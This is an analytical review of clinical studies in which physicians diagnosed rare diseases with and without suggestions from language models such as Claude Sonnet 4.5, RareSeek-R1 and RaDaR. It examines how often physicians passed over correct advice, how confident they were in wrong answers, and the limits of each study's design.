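In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians had to prompt the chatbot themselves, so some may never have seen its best diagnosis. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* by giving every physician the same complete AI answer for each case. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the correct disease first in 90% of the 40 rare-disease cases. The physicians averaged 48% on their own and 74% after seeing its answers, but would have scored 90% if they had copied its first choice every time.

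### Forty cases, answered twice

Researchers at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital chose 40 diseases from China's national list of rare diseases. Some, such as osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), mainly affect the skeleton, while others, such as some inherited disorders of nerve and muscle, begin elsewhere but often cause orthopaedic problems. Each disease had one short written case in Chinese, based on symptom descriptions in a national registry. The researchers removed disease names, genetic labels and any sign that would identify the disease by itself.

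The researchers first ran four language models on the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ranked the right disease first in 36 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 27. They chose Claude from the three that tied because its list of alternatives included a disease that the other two missed completely.

The 42 physicians were all orthopaedic specialists, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior. They worked through all 40 cases from memory and gave one diagnosis for each. Later the same day, they saw Claude's first choice, five alternatives and a brief rationale for each case, and answered again. Only an exact match with the reference diagnosis counted as correct.

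Intermediate physicians improved from 42.2% to 68.8% and senior physicians from 58.7% to 83.3%. Every physician improved, by between 17.5 and 35 percentage points.

### Counting the advice that physicians did not take

In the study, 42 physicians each answered all 40 cases before and after seeing Claude's answer, which gives 1,680 pairs of answers. Li and colleagues report how many pairs changed and in which direction. The split by rank in the first and third rows is calculated from their percentages.

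| | Intermediate | Senior | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 456 | 352 | 808 |
| Wrong, then right | 287 | 148 | 435 |
| Wrong both times | 337 | 100 | 437 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right after seeing Claude's answer** | 743 | 500 | 1,243 |
| **Claude's first choice right** | 972 | 540 | 1,512 |

Claude's first choice was right in 36 cases, and 42 physicians saw each of them, which makes 1,512 physician-case pairs. Physicians gave the right final answer only 1,243 times. So in at least 269 pairs, the physician had the right disease at the top of Claude's list and still gave a wrong final answer.

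The true number is higher than that minimum because physicians were sometimes right when Claude's first choice was wrong. The study's case-by-case results show that at least ten seniors solved one of the four cases that Claude got wrong, which raises the minimum to 279. They also show that physicians gave at most 88 right answers across those four cases, so the true number is between 279 and 357. Physicians therefore failed to use a correct first choice about a fifth of the time.

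This fraction includes the many cases in which the physician already had the right answer. A more informative measure is how often physicians who were wrong at first ended up right when Claude's first choice was right. Based on the published counts, this rate is between 49% and 61%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing in 46 physicians answering multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They also answered alone before seeing an AI's answer, and they took correct advice in 64% of the cases they had first got wrong. They did no better than the AI alone as well. The two rates are close enough to suggest that the orthopaedic physicians were not unusually stubborn, though picking an option from a list is easier than naming a rare disease.

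### Under-reliance without visible automation bias

The shortfall in the orthopaedic study is under-reliance, not automation bias. No physician went from a right answer to a wrong one.

The study was a weak test of automation bias, however. Claude's first choice was wrong in only four cases, and most physicians in both groups had already got those cases wrong on their own. A wrong first choice could have replaced a right answer in at most 80 of the 1,680 pairs, and possibly far fewer. A physician could also have switched from one wrong diagnosis to Claude's wrong one, but the study would have counted the answer as wrong both times. The zero result is good news about these 40 cases, but it is no reason to expect physicians to resist an AI that makes more mistakes.

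The study comes closest to complementarity in one of the four cases. The disease was asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, an inherited disorder in which short ribs and a narrow chest can restrict breathing. Claude put another disease first and listed this one among its alternatives. At most seven of the 15 senior physicians got it right alone, but at least ten did after seeing Claude's list. Some of them must have rejected Claude's first choice and picked the right disease from the alternatives, unless they thought of it themselves on a second look. Most intermediate physicians still got it wrong.

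But one case in which most senior physicians did better than Claude could not offset the hundreds of pairs in which physicians did not adopt a correct answer.

### Which physicians and which diseases

In this study, senior physicians took more of the correct advice than intermediate physicians did. When they were wrong at first and Claude's first choice was right, seniors ended up right between 60% and 74% of the time, and intermediate physicians between 46% and 56%. The exact figures depend on unpublished details, but the ranges don't overlap, so the difference holds within this study. It may not hold among other physicians, since there were only 15 seniors. The study's own test of whether AI's benefit depended on seniority was inconclusive.

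A plausible explanation is that recognising a rare disease is easier than recalling it. A senior physician who once read about a disease, or saw one patient with it, may not think of it unprompted but can see that it fits after seeing the name. A physician who has never come across the disease has little knowledge with which to judge whether it fits. If that is right, some of the under-reliance came from lack of knowledge rather than overconfidence.

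The rejected advice was also concentrated in particular diseases. In nine of the 36 cases that Claude got right, most intermediate physicians were still wrong after seeing its answer, and in four of those nine, most seniors were too. These nine cases account for at least 158, or more than two fifths, of the pairs in which physicians did not use a correct first choice. In the study's statistical model, answers varied far more between cases than between physicians, although Li and colleagues warn that the model may be unstable. A general distrust of AI would probably have spread the rejections more evenly, so something about those diseases, or the way the cases described them, seems to have made the right answer look wrong.

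### Why physicians may have kept wrong answers

The researchers did not record how confident physicians were or why they accepted or rejected Claude's suggestions, so the causes can only be inferred. Anchoring is an obvious candidate, because every physician had committed to a diagnosis before seeing Claude's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results from the start, and the other saw them only after giving provisional answers. Radiologists who answered first changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI's results from the start.

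Much of that resistance was justified, because about half of the AI's flags were false alarms by the study's standard. Order may explain part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. The difference between the two orders was small, as was the overall difference in the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues. The orthopaedic physicians also corrected half of their wrong answers after seeing Claude's answers, so committing to an answer did not stop them from changing it.

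The instructions may have contributed to physicians rejecting correct suggestions. Before the second round, the researchers warned them that Claude's suggestions might be incomplete or wrong and told them to rely on the clinical information and their own expertise. This is sensible advice in a hospital, where accepting a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. But physicians who are warned about errors and don't know that the AI was right in 36 of the 40 cases can reasonably be more cautious than its accuracy warrants.

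The physicians also could not look up an unfamiliar diagnosis, because the researchers barred books, guidelines and internet searches between the rounds. A physician who had barely heard of Claude's first choice could judge it only by the short rationale. In a clinic, the same physician could spend two minutes reading about the disease. This restriction could have caused much of the under-reliance, especially if lack of knowledge was the main problem, and it is the strongest reason to expect a smaller shortfall in practice.

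A longer explanation might not have helped. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians answered first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading its analysis and reasoning. Their scores rose after they saw the list, but reading the reasoning brought no significant further gain. The gains came from physicians who were not haematologists, while haematologists started with high scores and did not improve significantly. With only 140 sets of answers, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the reasoning.

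Whether physicians accept correct advice may depend more on having evidence they can inspect than on the length of the explanation. In the skin-disease study, the AI showed the passages on which it had based its answer. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer from the AI 77% of the time when they judged that at least one passage supported it, and 34% of the time when they judged that none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the quality of the passages at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its passages more favourably. Physicians were also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the passages seemed to support it, so adding sources could reduce under-reliance but increase automation bias.

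Tiredness is another possible explanation. Each orthopaedic physician made 80 diagnoses in a day, unpaid, and some of the 437 answers that stayed wrong may have come from physicians who barely read Claude's answers. The researchers did not record how long anyone spent reading them.

### Liking the tool did not predict improvement

After the second round, physicians answered eight questions about Claude's help, including its trustworthiness, safety and usefulness and whether they would recommend it. Most average ratings fell between "agree" and "strongly agree", and the two ranks gave similar ratings. Physicians' average ratings had almost no correlation with their gains in accuracy (−0.06).

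Attitudes may still matter. Every physician improved and most gave high ratings, so there was too little variation to reveal much of a correlation. But the physicians were broadly happy with a tool whose correct advice they often didn't take, so a hospital could not use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its staff were under-relying on an AI.

### How far the limits of the study matter

The study's weaknesses affect its three main results differently: the physicians' improvement, Claude's 90%, and the correct advice that physicians left unused.

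The improvement of about 26 points is probably larger than what Claude would add in practice. Physicians saw the same cases twice in a day, and some might have corrected themselves on a second look without help. The ban on references also lowered their starting score. Looking things up helped the general physicians in the MAI-DxO study, so physicians here might have found some of what Claude supplied in a textbook. Neither problem explains why physicians still scored below Claude. A second look should have helped them close the gap.

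The comparison with unaided physicians favoured Claude in two more ways. Orthopaedic physicians normally rely on X-rays and physical examination, but these cases had only text. The researchers also asked Claude for a first choice and five alternatives, which may have prompted it to consider more possibilities, while physicians gave a single diagnosis. By the second round, physicians had Claude's alternatives too, so the difference in format can't explain much of the remaining gap. In a clinic, a physician may reject an AI's suggestion because of something on a scan that the AI never received. Here, physicians and Claude had the same text, so physicians who rejected a correct answer could not have done so because they had better information about the patient.

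Claude solved 36 of the 40 cases (90%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. Li and colleagues also counted a case as solved by a group if more than half its members got it right. By this count, intermediate physicians with Claude's help solved 27 cases, and seniors with its help solved 33. The gap between Claude and the intermediate group is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between Claude and the seniors is not, so seniors with AI might match the AI alone on another 40 diseases.

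Contamination may have raised Claude's score too. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of 121 diseases from the same registry and called them publicly available web text. A model could have been trained on those descriptions with the disease names attached, and removing the names before the test would not prevent that. ChatGPT-4o listed the right disease first in 94 of the 121 cases and among its six answers in 109.

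Even without contamination, a case built from a registry's description of a disease is likely to resemble a textbook entry more than a patient. Real patients often lack some typical signs and have unrelated complaints. In the Chengdu study, which used unpublished admission records, o1-preview included the right disease among its ten suggestions for only 70% of 158 patients. The comparison is rough because o1-preview is an older model and the diseases were different, but Claude would probably score below 90% on real orthopaedic patients.

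The finding that physicians rejected correct advice would stand even if Claude's score were lower, because they had the right answer in front of them whether Claude reached it by reasoning or by memory. But a lower score would change how much accuracy they lost through caution. If Claude were right in 60% of cases instead of 90%, physicians would have less correct advice to reject and more wrong advice to catch, so the same caution might leave them level with Claude or ahead of it.

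Of the study's limitations, exact-match scoring is the most likely to have inflated the count of unused advice. "Dystonia" scored zero when the reference diagnosis was "primary hereditary dystonia", so a physician who agreed with Claude but wrote down a broader name would count as having rejected its answer. The researchers accepted true synonyms, and physicians could copy the exact name from the screen, so this seems unlikely to explain most of the 279 or more pairs. But the researchers don't report how many wrong answers were nearly right, and many of those would still have sent the patient to the right specialist.

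## RareSeek-R1: junior, middle and senior doctors with the same AI

In the orthopaedic study, Claude was right so often that physicians had little room to improve on it. They had much more room with RareSeek-R1, a language model for rare diseases, which was right in only 58% of cases in a similar experiment. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed its answers to nine physicians at three levels of seniority in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*. Junior physicians with the AI scored a little below the AI alone, mid-level physicians scored about the same as it, and senior physicians scored about nine percentage points above it.

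### A model trained on hospital records

Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 149,000 texts, including published case reports, artificial cases built from lists of disease signs, and 48,852 hospital records of patients with a rare disease. They then trained it on 17,477 examples of step-by-step reasoning from a patient's findings to a diagnosis. Clinicians wrote 500 of these, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 generated the rest. GPT-4o screened the generated examples, and clinicians reviewed the doubtful ones.

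RareSeek-R1 can also retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database that links signs, genes, gene variants and diseases. For a patient with low muscle tone and rapid weight gain, the program follows the links from those signs to associated diseases. It ranks these diseases, giving more weight to distinctive signs, and adds the results to the model's input.

Without retrieval, the model had a top-1 recall of 68.4% on 4,306 records that Yang and colleagues had kept out of training. When it received only the HPO terms that a program had extracted from those records, its recall fell to 19.2%, a steeper drop than RaDaR's.

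### Nine physicians and 110 records

The human study used 110 records of patients who each had one of 12 neurological or inherited metabolic diseases. Three junior, three middle-ranking and three senior physicians diagnosed the patients from the text of the records, without books, search or other tools. Two weeks later, they diagnosed the same patients again with RareSeek-R1's suggestions and reasoning.

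| | Alone (top-1) | With the AI (top-1) | Gain | Difference from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 37.6% | 54.5% | +16.9 | −3.7 |
| Middle-ranking physicians | 47.9% | 59.7% | +11.8 | +1.5 |
| Senior physicians | 57.6% | 67.0% | +9.4 | +8.8 |
| RareSeek-R1 with retrieval | 58.2% | | | |

The last column uses the AI's score with retrieval because physicians saw the answers from that version. Without retrieval, the AI scored 47.3%. All three groups of physicians scored higher than that with help from the version with retrieval.

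In one case, a physician first diagnosed Angelman syndrome and changed to the correct diagnosis, Prader-Willi syndrome, after reading the AI's reasoning. Both genetic disorders delay development and usually involve the same region of chromosome 15. The reasoning included the patient's low muscle tone, rapid weight gain with abdominal obesity, and lack of a family history of obesity or diabetes. Low muscle tone is common in both disorders, so the weight gain was probably the more useful clue. These findings were already in the record, so the physician could check them. In a clinic, genetic testing might have caught the mistake anyway, since the usual first test for either disorder also detects most cases of the other.

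Juniors gained the most, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but like the orthopaedic physicians, they would have gained even more by copying the AI's first answer every time. The AI was right in 64 of the 110 cases and juniors with its help averaged 60, so they must have passed over at least four correct answers on average. A study with only these juniors would have found that physicians made the AI's answers slightly worse, and would have missed the complementarity found among the seniors.

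### What the seniors may have added

Senior physicians averaged about 63 correct diagnoses alone and 74 with the AI. The AI's first answer was right in 64 cases, so seniors using it must have solved, on average, at least ten of the 46 cases it got wrong. The physicians and the AI worked from the same records, so the obvious explanation is that seniors had knowledge of these diseases that the AI lacked or did not use.

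The seniors may have gained their lead by picking the right disease from lower down RareSeek-R1's list, rather than by thinking of diseases the AI had missed completely. On the 4,306 records, the correct disease was in second to fifth place on the list in about 12% of cases. If the same was true of the 110 records, that would be about 13 cases, enough to account for the lead. Picking correctly would still require knowing how to tell the listed diseases apart.

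Seniors in the RareSeek-R1 study finished ahead of their AI partly because they started less than one point behind it, so they could overtake it without accepting nearly all its correct answers. In the orthopaedic study by Li and colleagues, seniors scored almost the same alone and improved far more with AI, but still finished below Claude. With a stronger model, the RareSeek-R1 seniors might no longer finish ahead.

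### Three physicians per level

Three seniors are too few to show that senior physicians in general would beat this AI. Suppose the three scored 60%, 67% and 74% with its help. Their average would be 67%, but the 95% confidence interval for the average of similar physicians would run from about 50% to 84%, which includes the AI's 58%. The interval would exclude 58% only if the three scores, evenly spaced, were within about seven points of each other. Yang and colleagues do not report individual scores, so readers cannot check how close they were.

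The 110 cases also cover only 12 diseases, an average of about nine cases each. The seniors' lead over the AI was about ten cases, so if the AI consistently confused one disease with another and the seniors knew the difference, that disease alone could account for most of their lead. Checking this would require results for each disease, but the paper gives only the totals.

Seniors scored highest and juniors lowest in both readings, so the groups probably differed in how well they knew these 12 diseases. It is less clear that seniority was the reason, because the paper doesn't define the three levels in years or give the physicians' specialties. The seniors may have included more specialists in neurology or metabolic disease.

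The study of rare blood diseases by Yu and colleagues better separates experience from specialist knowledge. It compared four groups of seven physicians: those just past residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Before seeing o1's suggestions, the attending physicians from other specialties did significantly worse than both groups of haematologists, as did those just past residency. This suggests that knowing the field mattered more than seniority. Afterwards, the four groups no longer differed significantly, although with five cases per physician the study could easily have missed a difference. It also didn't directly compare the physicians' accuracy with the AI's, so it can't show whether the haematologists would have beaten o1.

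Larger studies of medical imaging give mixed evidence on seniority. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Neither years of experience nor a specialism in chest imaging reliably predicted how much a radiologist improved with AI. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* looked at final accuracy and found that juniors using AI were less accurate than seniors using it, but only after adjusting for the type of scan.

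The radiology study is also a reason to be cautious about the juniors' 17-point gain. People who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time, with or without AI. When Yu, Moehring and colleagues measured radiologists' starting accuracy and their improvement on the same cases, the weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each measurement. Yang and colleagues grouped physicians by seniority instead of by their first scores, which reduces this problem. But with only three juniors, the group could still have started low by chance.

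### A second reading without a control group

No group read the records a second time without the AI, so, as in the orthopaedic study, some of the improvement may have come from rereading them.

A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading, as a study of AMIE, Google's language model for diagnosis, shows. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 clinicians tried to diagnose 302 difficult NEJM cases. They first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and standard references or those tools plus AMIE, assigned at random. Top-1 recall was 15.9% before any help, 25.2% with AMIE and 24.3% with search alone.

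Clinicians gained nine points at top-1 with AMIE and more than eight with search alone, so without the search group, the whole gain would have seemed to come from AMIE. AMIE's benefit was clearer in the longer lists, where top-10 recall was 51.8% with AMIE and 44.5% with search alone. Some of the search group's gain came from looking things up, which the physicians in the RareSeek-R1 study were not allowed to do during either reading. A second look by itself would therefore probably have helped them by less than eight points, but nobody measured the effect.

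The seniors' final score was higher than the AI's, whatever caused their improvement. Complementarity also requires them to do better with the AI than without it, and the study can't fully establish that because it had no control group. If a second look alone would have raised the seniors to 62%, for example, the AI would have added five points instead of nine. Chen and colleagues' randomized trial of RaDaR did include a comparison group, in which physicians used internet search.

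### Whether physicians remembered the cases

Physicians may have remembered some of the records after two weeks. Between the two readings, they could have thought about the difficult ones or looked up a disease. Any of these could have raised the second score without help from the AI.

A two-week gap between readings is common in research on medical images. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed experiments in which people might remember images from an earlier reading and found a median gap of 14 days. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found gaps ranging from one week to six months, though some studies had none. Earlier research that Haygood and colleagues cite found slightly better-than-chance memory after minutes to days, and no conscious memory after 50 days.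 Two weeks falls between these intervals, and written records may be easier or harder to remember than scans.

Haygood and colleagues recommend that half the participants do the two readings in the opposite order, so that any benefit from memory cancels out. This is harder when one reading includes an AI's diagnosis, because a physician who sees the diagnosis first might remember it during the unaided reading. Giving each physician different cases with and without the AI would avoid the problem.

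Yang and colleagues also write that physicians "reviewed and revised their diagnostic conclusions" in the second round, which may mean that they could see their first answers. If so, memory mattered less, but anchoring on those answers may have made them less willing to accept the AI's suggestions.

### Where the records came from

The paper does not identify the hospital that supplied the 110 records, so readers cannot confirm whether that hospital also supplied training data. It probably did, because Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, where most of the researchers work, supplied the 4,306 records in the main test and many of the training records. The other named source of training records was a platform covering 82 hospitals in Tianjin. Yang and colleagues also tested RareSeek-R1 on 283 records from hospitals on that platform that had not contributed training data.

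RareSeek-R1 probably hadn't memorised the 110 records, since it solved fewer than half of them without retrieval. But a model can also benefit from learning how a hospital writes its notes and which diseases it usually sees. RareSeek-R1 led GPT-5 by at least 20 points on the Guangzhou records and by about 14 on the Tianjin ones, as one would expect if it had an advantage on records from a familiar hospital. The two sets covered different diseases, though, which could also explain the difference. RareSeek-R1's own score was slightly higher in Tianjin (71.9%) than in Guangzhou (68.4%), which seems to count against such an advantage, but the Tianjin records were apparently easier, because GPT-5 also did better on them.

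Such an advantage would have raised the AI's score on the 110 records, so it can't explain why seniors did better than the AI. At an unfamiliar hospital, the AI might score lower, and seniors might outscore it by a wider margin but get less help from it.

The physicians may also have had an advantage. The paper does not identify their hospital either, but if it was the one that supplied the records, they would have known which rare diseases it often treats, and the seniors might even have recognised some patients. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reference diagnoses mostly reflect clinicians' judgment, not genetic or other molecular confirmation. Seniors from the same hospital could therefore have scored well partly because they diagnose patients in the same way as the colleagues who set those diagnoses. Their lead over the AI might be smaller on patients from elsewhere.

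## RaDaR: a randomized trial with higher accuracy and more overconfidence

RaDaR (short for Rare Disease navigatoR) is the language model that outscored DeepRare on full patient records. Its trial, unlike the RareSeek-R1 study, included a group of physicians who read the records a second time without the AI. Chen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that physicians who used RaDaR and internet search diagnosed 49.4% of rare-disease cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for physicians who used search alone. But when the physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they were much more likely to be confident in their answer.

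RaDaR has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a twentieth as many as the full DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. To make a synthetic case, a program drew signs of a disease from Orphanet and mixed in a few signs of similar diseases. GPT-4o wrote a patient's history from these signs alone, then received the disease's name and corrected any mistakes. The synthetic cases covered many diseases that the published ones did not. Anyone can download the model, so a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere.

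### Five cases each, with and without RaDaR

Chen and colleagues recruited physicians through social media in January 2026 and randomized 84 of them. The 84 came from 28 hospitals and worked in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology. Those who finished had a median of four years' experience. The 50 cases came from patients with a confirmed rare disease at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers cut off each record before the point where the diagnosis or the result of a decisive test, such as genetic testing, appeared.

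Each physician received five cases from their own specialty. They first diagnosed each case from memory, then again with either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR. The search-only group was told not to use any language model.

| | Search alone | Search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy from memory | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
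| Time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

AI help raised physicians' accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases, with no measurable difference in time.

Physicians with RaDaR improved by 36 points between their first and second answers, and physicians with search alone improved by 16.5 points. As in the AMIE study, much of the improvement could therefore have happened without the AI.

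The analysis left out the eight physicians who didn't finish. If the groups started with the planned 42 physicians each, six dropped out of the RaDaR group and two out of the search group. These dropouts could have biased the result if physicians who were doing badly with RaDaR gave up, but they can't explain the whole difference. Even if all six RaDaR dropouts had scored zero and both search dropouts had scored 100%, the RaDaR group would still have led by 42% to 31%.

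The reviewers marked fairly leniently, accepting "closely related" diagnoses as well as exact ones. They didn't know which group an answer came from, so the leniency should not have favoured either group.

### No score for RaDaR alone

Chen and colleagues don't report a score for RaDaR alone on the trial's 50 cases. The trial therefore shows that RaDaR helped physicians, but not whether they did better or worse than RaDaR would have done alone.

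It is tempting to fill the gap with RaDaR's top-5 recall of 66.9% on 211 records from the same hospital, which would put the physicians about 17 points below the model. But that score covers a list of five diseases, whereas the physicians' score, according to the paper's methods, was for their final diagnosis. (A figure caption instead says that physicians had to include the disease in a list, so even this is not certain.)

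The 211 records may also have contained more information. The researchers cut them off only where the diagnosis first appeared by name, so some could still have included the results of decisive tests. On a public set of cases, RaDaR's top-5 recall was 70.3% when the text continued up to the final diagnosis and 42.5% when it stopped before the diagnostic tests. However, scoring was stricter for the 211 records, because only an exact match or a synonym counted.

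RaDaR's score on the trial cases could therefore be above or below the physicians' 49.4%. The researchers could find out by running the model on the same 50 cases and having the same reviewers score its answers.

### How the trial measured overconfidence

After each case, physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated a calibration error for each physician:

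$$E = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}|y_i - c_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the physician got case $i$ right and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is the physician's confidence. Suppose a rating of 4 becomes 0.75 and a rating of 2 becomes 0.25. A physician who rates all five answers 4 and gets two right has errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.55. If the same physician had rated the three wrong answers 2, the average would have been 0.25.

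The average error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it (p = 0.02). Chen and colleagues interpret this as worse calibration, but the formula has a flaw that could produce the same difference without it. Suppose a physician has a 28% chance of being right on every case and always reports exactly 28% confidence. That physician is perfectly calibrated, but the expected error is

$$0.28 \times 0.72 + 0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.40$$

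If a physician has a 28% chance of being right and always reports 28%, the expected error is 0.40. At 49%, it is 0.50. The errors in the trial were very close to these, at 0.39 without RaDaR and 0.48 with it. The increase in error could therefore be due entirely to RaDaR raising accuracy from 28% to nearly 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

Lai, Gross and Shen explain in *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011) that a score of this kind is "not proper", meaning that honest forecasts don't always get the best expected score. The physician with a 28% chance of being right could reduce the expected error from 0.40 to 0.28 by reporting 0% confidence instead of 28%.

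### When the assisted physician is wrong

Physicians' confidence in their wrong answers is the better evidence of overconfidence. With RaDaR, physicians rated their confidence as high or very high in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% for physicians with search alone. The answer counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Search alone | Search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
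| Right | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |
| All answers | 200 | 180 |

RaDaR reduced the share of patients who would receive a wrong diagnosis from 72% with search alone to 51%, but it increased the share who would receive a confident wrong diagnosis from 20% to 33%. Physicians were confident in about two in three of their wrong diagnoses when they used RaDaR, compared with about one in four when they used search alone.

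Overconfidence matters because doubt often leads a physician to keep looking. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, found that physicians' confidence affects whether they order tests, prescribe drugs or refer patients to specialists. When a physician is unsure about a wrong diagnosis, the patient may soon get another test or see someone who knows the disease. If the physician is sure, the patient may start treatment for the wrong disease, and nobody may reconsider until the treatment fails. RaDaR could therefore lengthen the search for a diagnosis for some patients, although the trial did not measure what physicians would have done next.

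However, confident answers were about as reliable with RaDaR as without it. Chen and colleagues report that physicians in both groups were similarly confident when they were right. If every right answer had carried high confidence, 60% of the confident answers would have been right with RaDaR and 59% without it. If some right answers carried less confidence, both figures would be lower but still close. Physicians in both groups were too confident when they felt sure, and those with RaDaR felt sure much more often.

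The simplest explanation is that physicians believed RaDaR when it was wrong. RaDaR shows its reasoning, which can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. FriendliAI's *RaDaR 32B* reproduces the model's documentation, which includes a warning that its answers may be "overconfident". But the trial report doesn't include how many of the confident wrong answers matched RaDaR's suggestions. Some physicians may instead have kept their own wrong diagnosis and felt surer of it after finding it on RaDaR's list. Experiments that deliberately give physicians wrong advice can test the first explanation more directly.

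Research outside medicine suggests that how people use AI advice may matter. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who asked for the AI's advice. In the second, seeing the advice had no such effect. The paper suggests that the effect comes from choosing to rely on the AI rather than from merely seeing its answer. Physicians in the RaDaR trial could use the model as much or as little as they liked, so their situation was closer to the first study.

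The confidence analysis was exploratory, so its estimates are not firm and should be tested in another trial. Chen and colleagues also did not test the split among wrong answers statistically. The 91 wrong answers in the RaDaR group came from at most 36 physicians, so a few who always reported high confidence could have raised the percentage. Still, a gap of 39 points is large enough that a hospital introducing such a tool should check for overconfidence.

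### Listing the disease before physicians suspected it

Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR could have suggested the right disease earlier in patients' care. They took the records of 113 patients from Peking Union and Xuanwu hospitals who eventually received a rare-disease diagnosis but whose physicians had not suspected it at first. They gave RaDaR each patient's record as it stood at each visit and asked for up to ten possible diseases. Reviewers compared the first visit at which RaDaR listed the right disease with the first at which a physician recorded a suspicion of it or ordered a test specific to it.

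RaDaR listed the disease before the recorded suspicion in 69 patients (61.1%) and at the same visit in 29 (25.7%). It missed the disease in the other 15. One patient had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and earlier genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit. The mutation behind this disease is often present in only some tissues, so blood tests can miss it. Physicians considered the disease at the fourth visit, and a genetic test on a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis.

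The average lead was 1.6 visits, or 1.9 months. Only 13 of the 113 patients had a lead of more than three months. The abstract also describes the lead as 50% of the time between a patient's first visit to the hospital and the recorded suspicion. That figure is an average of each patient's percentage, so eliminating a two-week wait counts as much as eliminating a two-year wait. The average wait at the hospital was 5.8 months, and the average lead was 32% of that.

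On average, 46 months passed between the first symptoms and the recorded suspicion, and 40 of those months came before patients first visited these hospitals. The lead was about 4% of the total. Chen and colleagues suggest that RaDaR might save more time if physicians used it earlier, which is plausible, but local clinics may have less complete records.

### What the lead time leaves out

A lead of 1.9 months depends on a physician noticing the right disease on the list, believing it and ordering the right test straight away. The orthopaedic physicians who saw Claude's correct first choice often didn't adopt it, and here the right disease could be lower on a list of ten. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 61.1% counts all ten places or only the first five.) Physicians may also have suspected some diseases earlier without writing them down.

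The method could not produce a negative lead, because the researchers stopped running RaDaR at the visit where physicians first suspected the disease. If RaDaR would have needed two more visits to find the disease, the patient counted as a miss. RaDaR also got credit for the first visit at which the disease appeared on its list, even if it later dropped off. Lucky guesses could therefore raise the average lead, with no penalty for wrong ones.

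In a hospital, even if a list of ten diseases included the right one, a physician who followed up the other nine could order many unnecessary tests. The study didn't count these false leads. As in the PhenoBrain and DeepRare studies, every patient had a rare disease, so the results also can't show how often using RaDaR would lead to rare-disease tests for someone with a common illness.

Studies that search for rare diseases among ordinary patients suggest that there could be many false leads. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 42 sets of rules for finding 34 rare diseases in British general practice records, with two million patients as controls. Several of the researchers work for Mendelian, the company that developed the rules. Among patients flagged before their diagnosis, the median time between flag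 and diagnosis ranged from one month to 170 months, depending on the disease. But for the median set of rules, only about 3% of the people flagged would have the disease, so physicians would need to review roughly 32 people to find one case.

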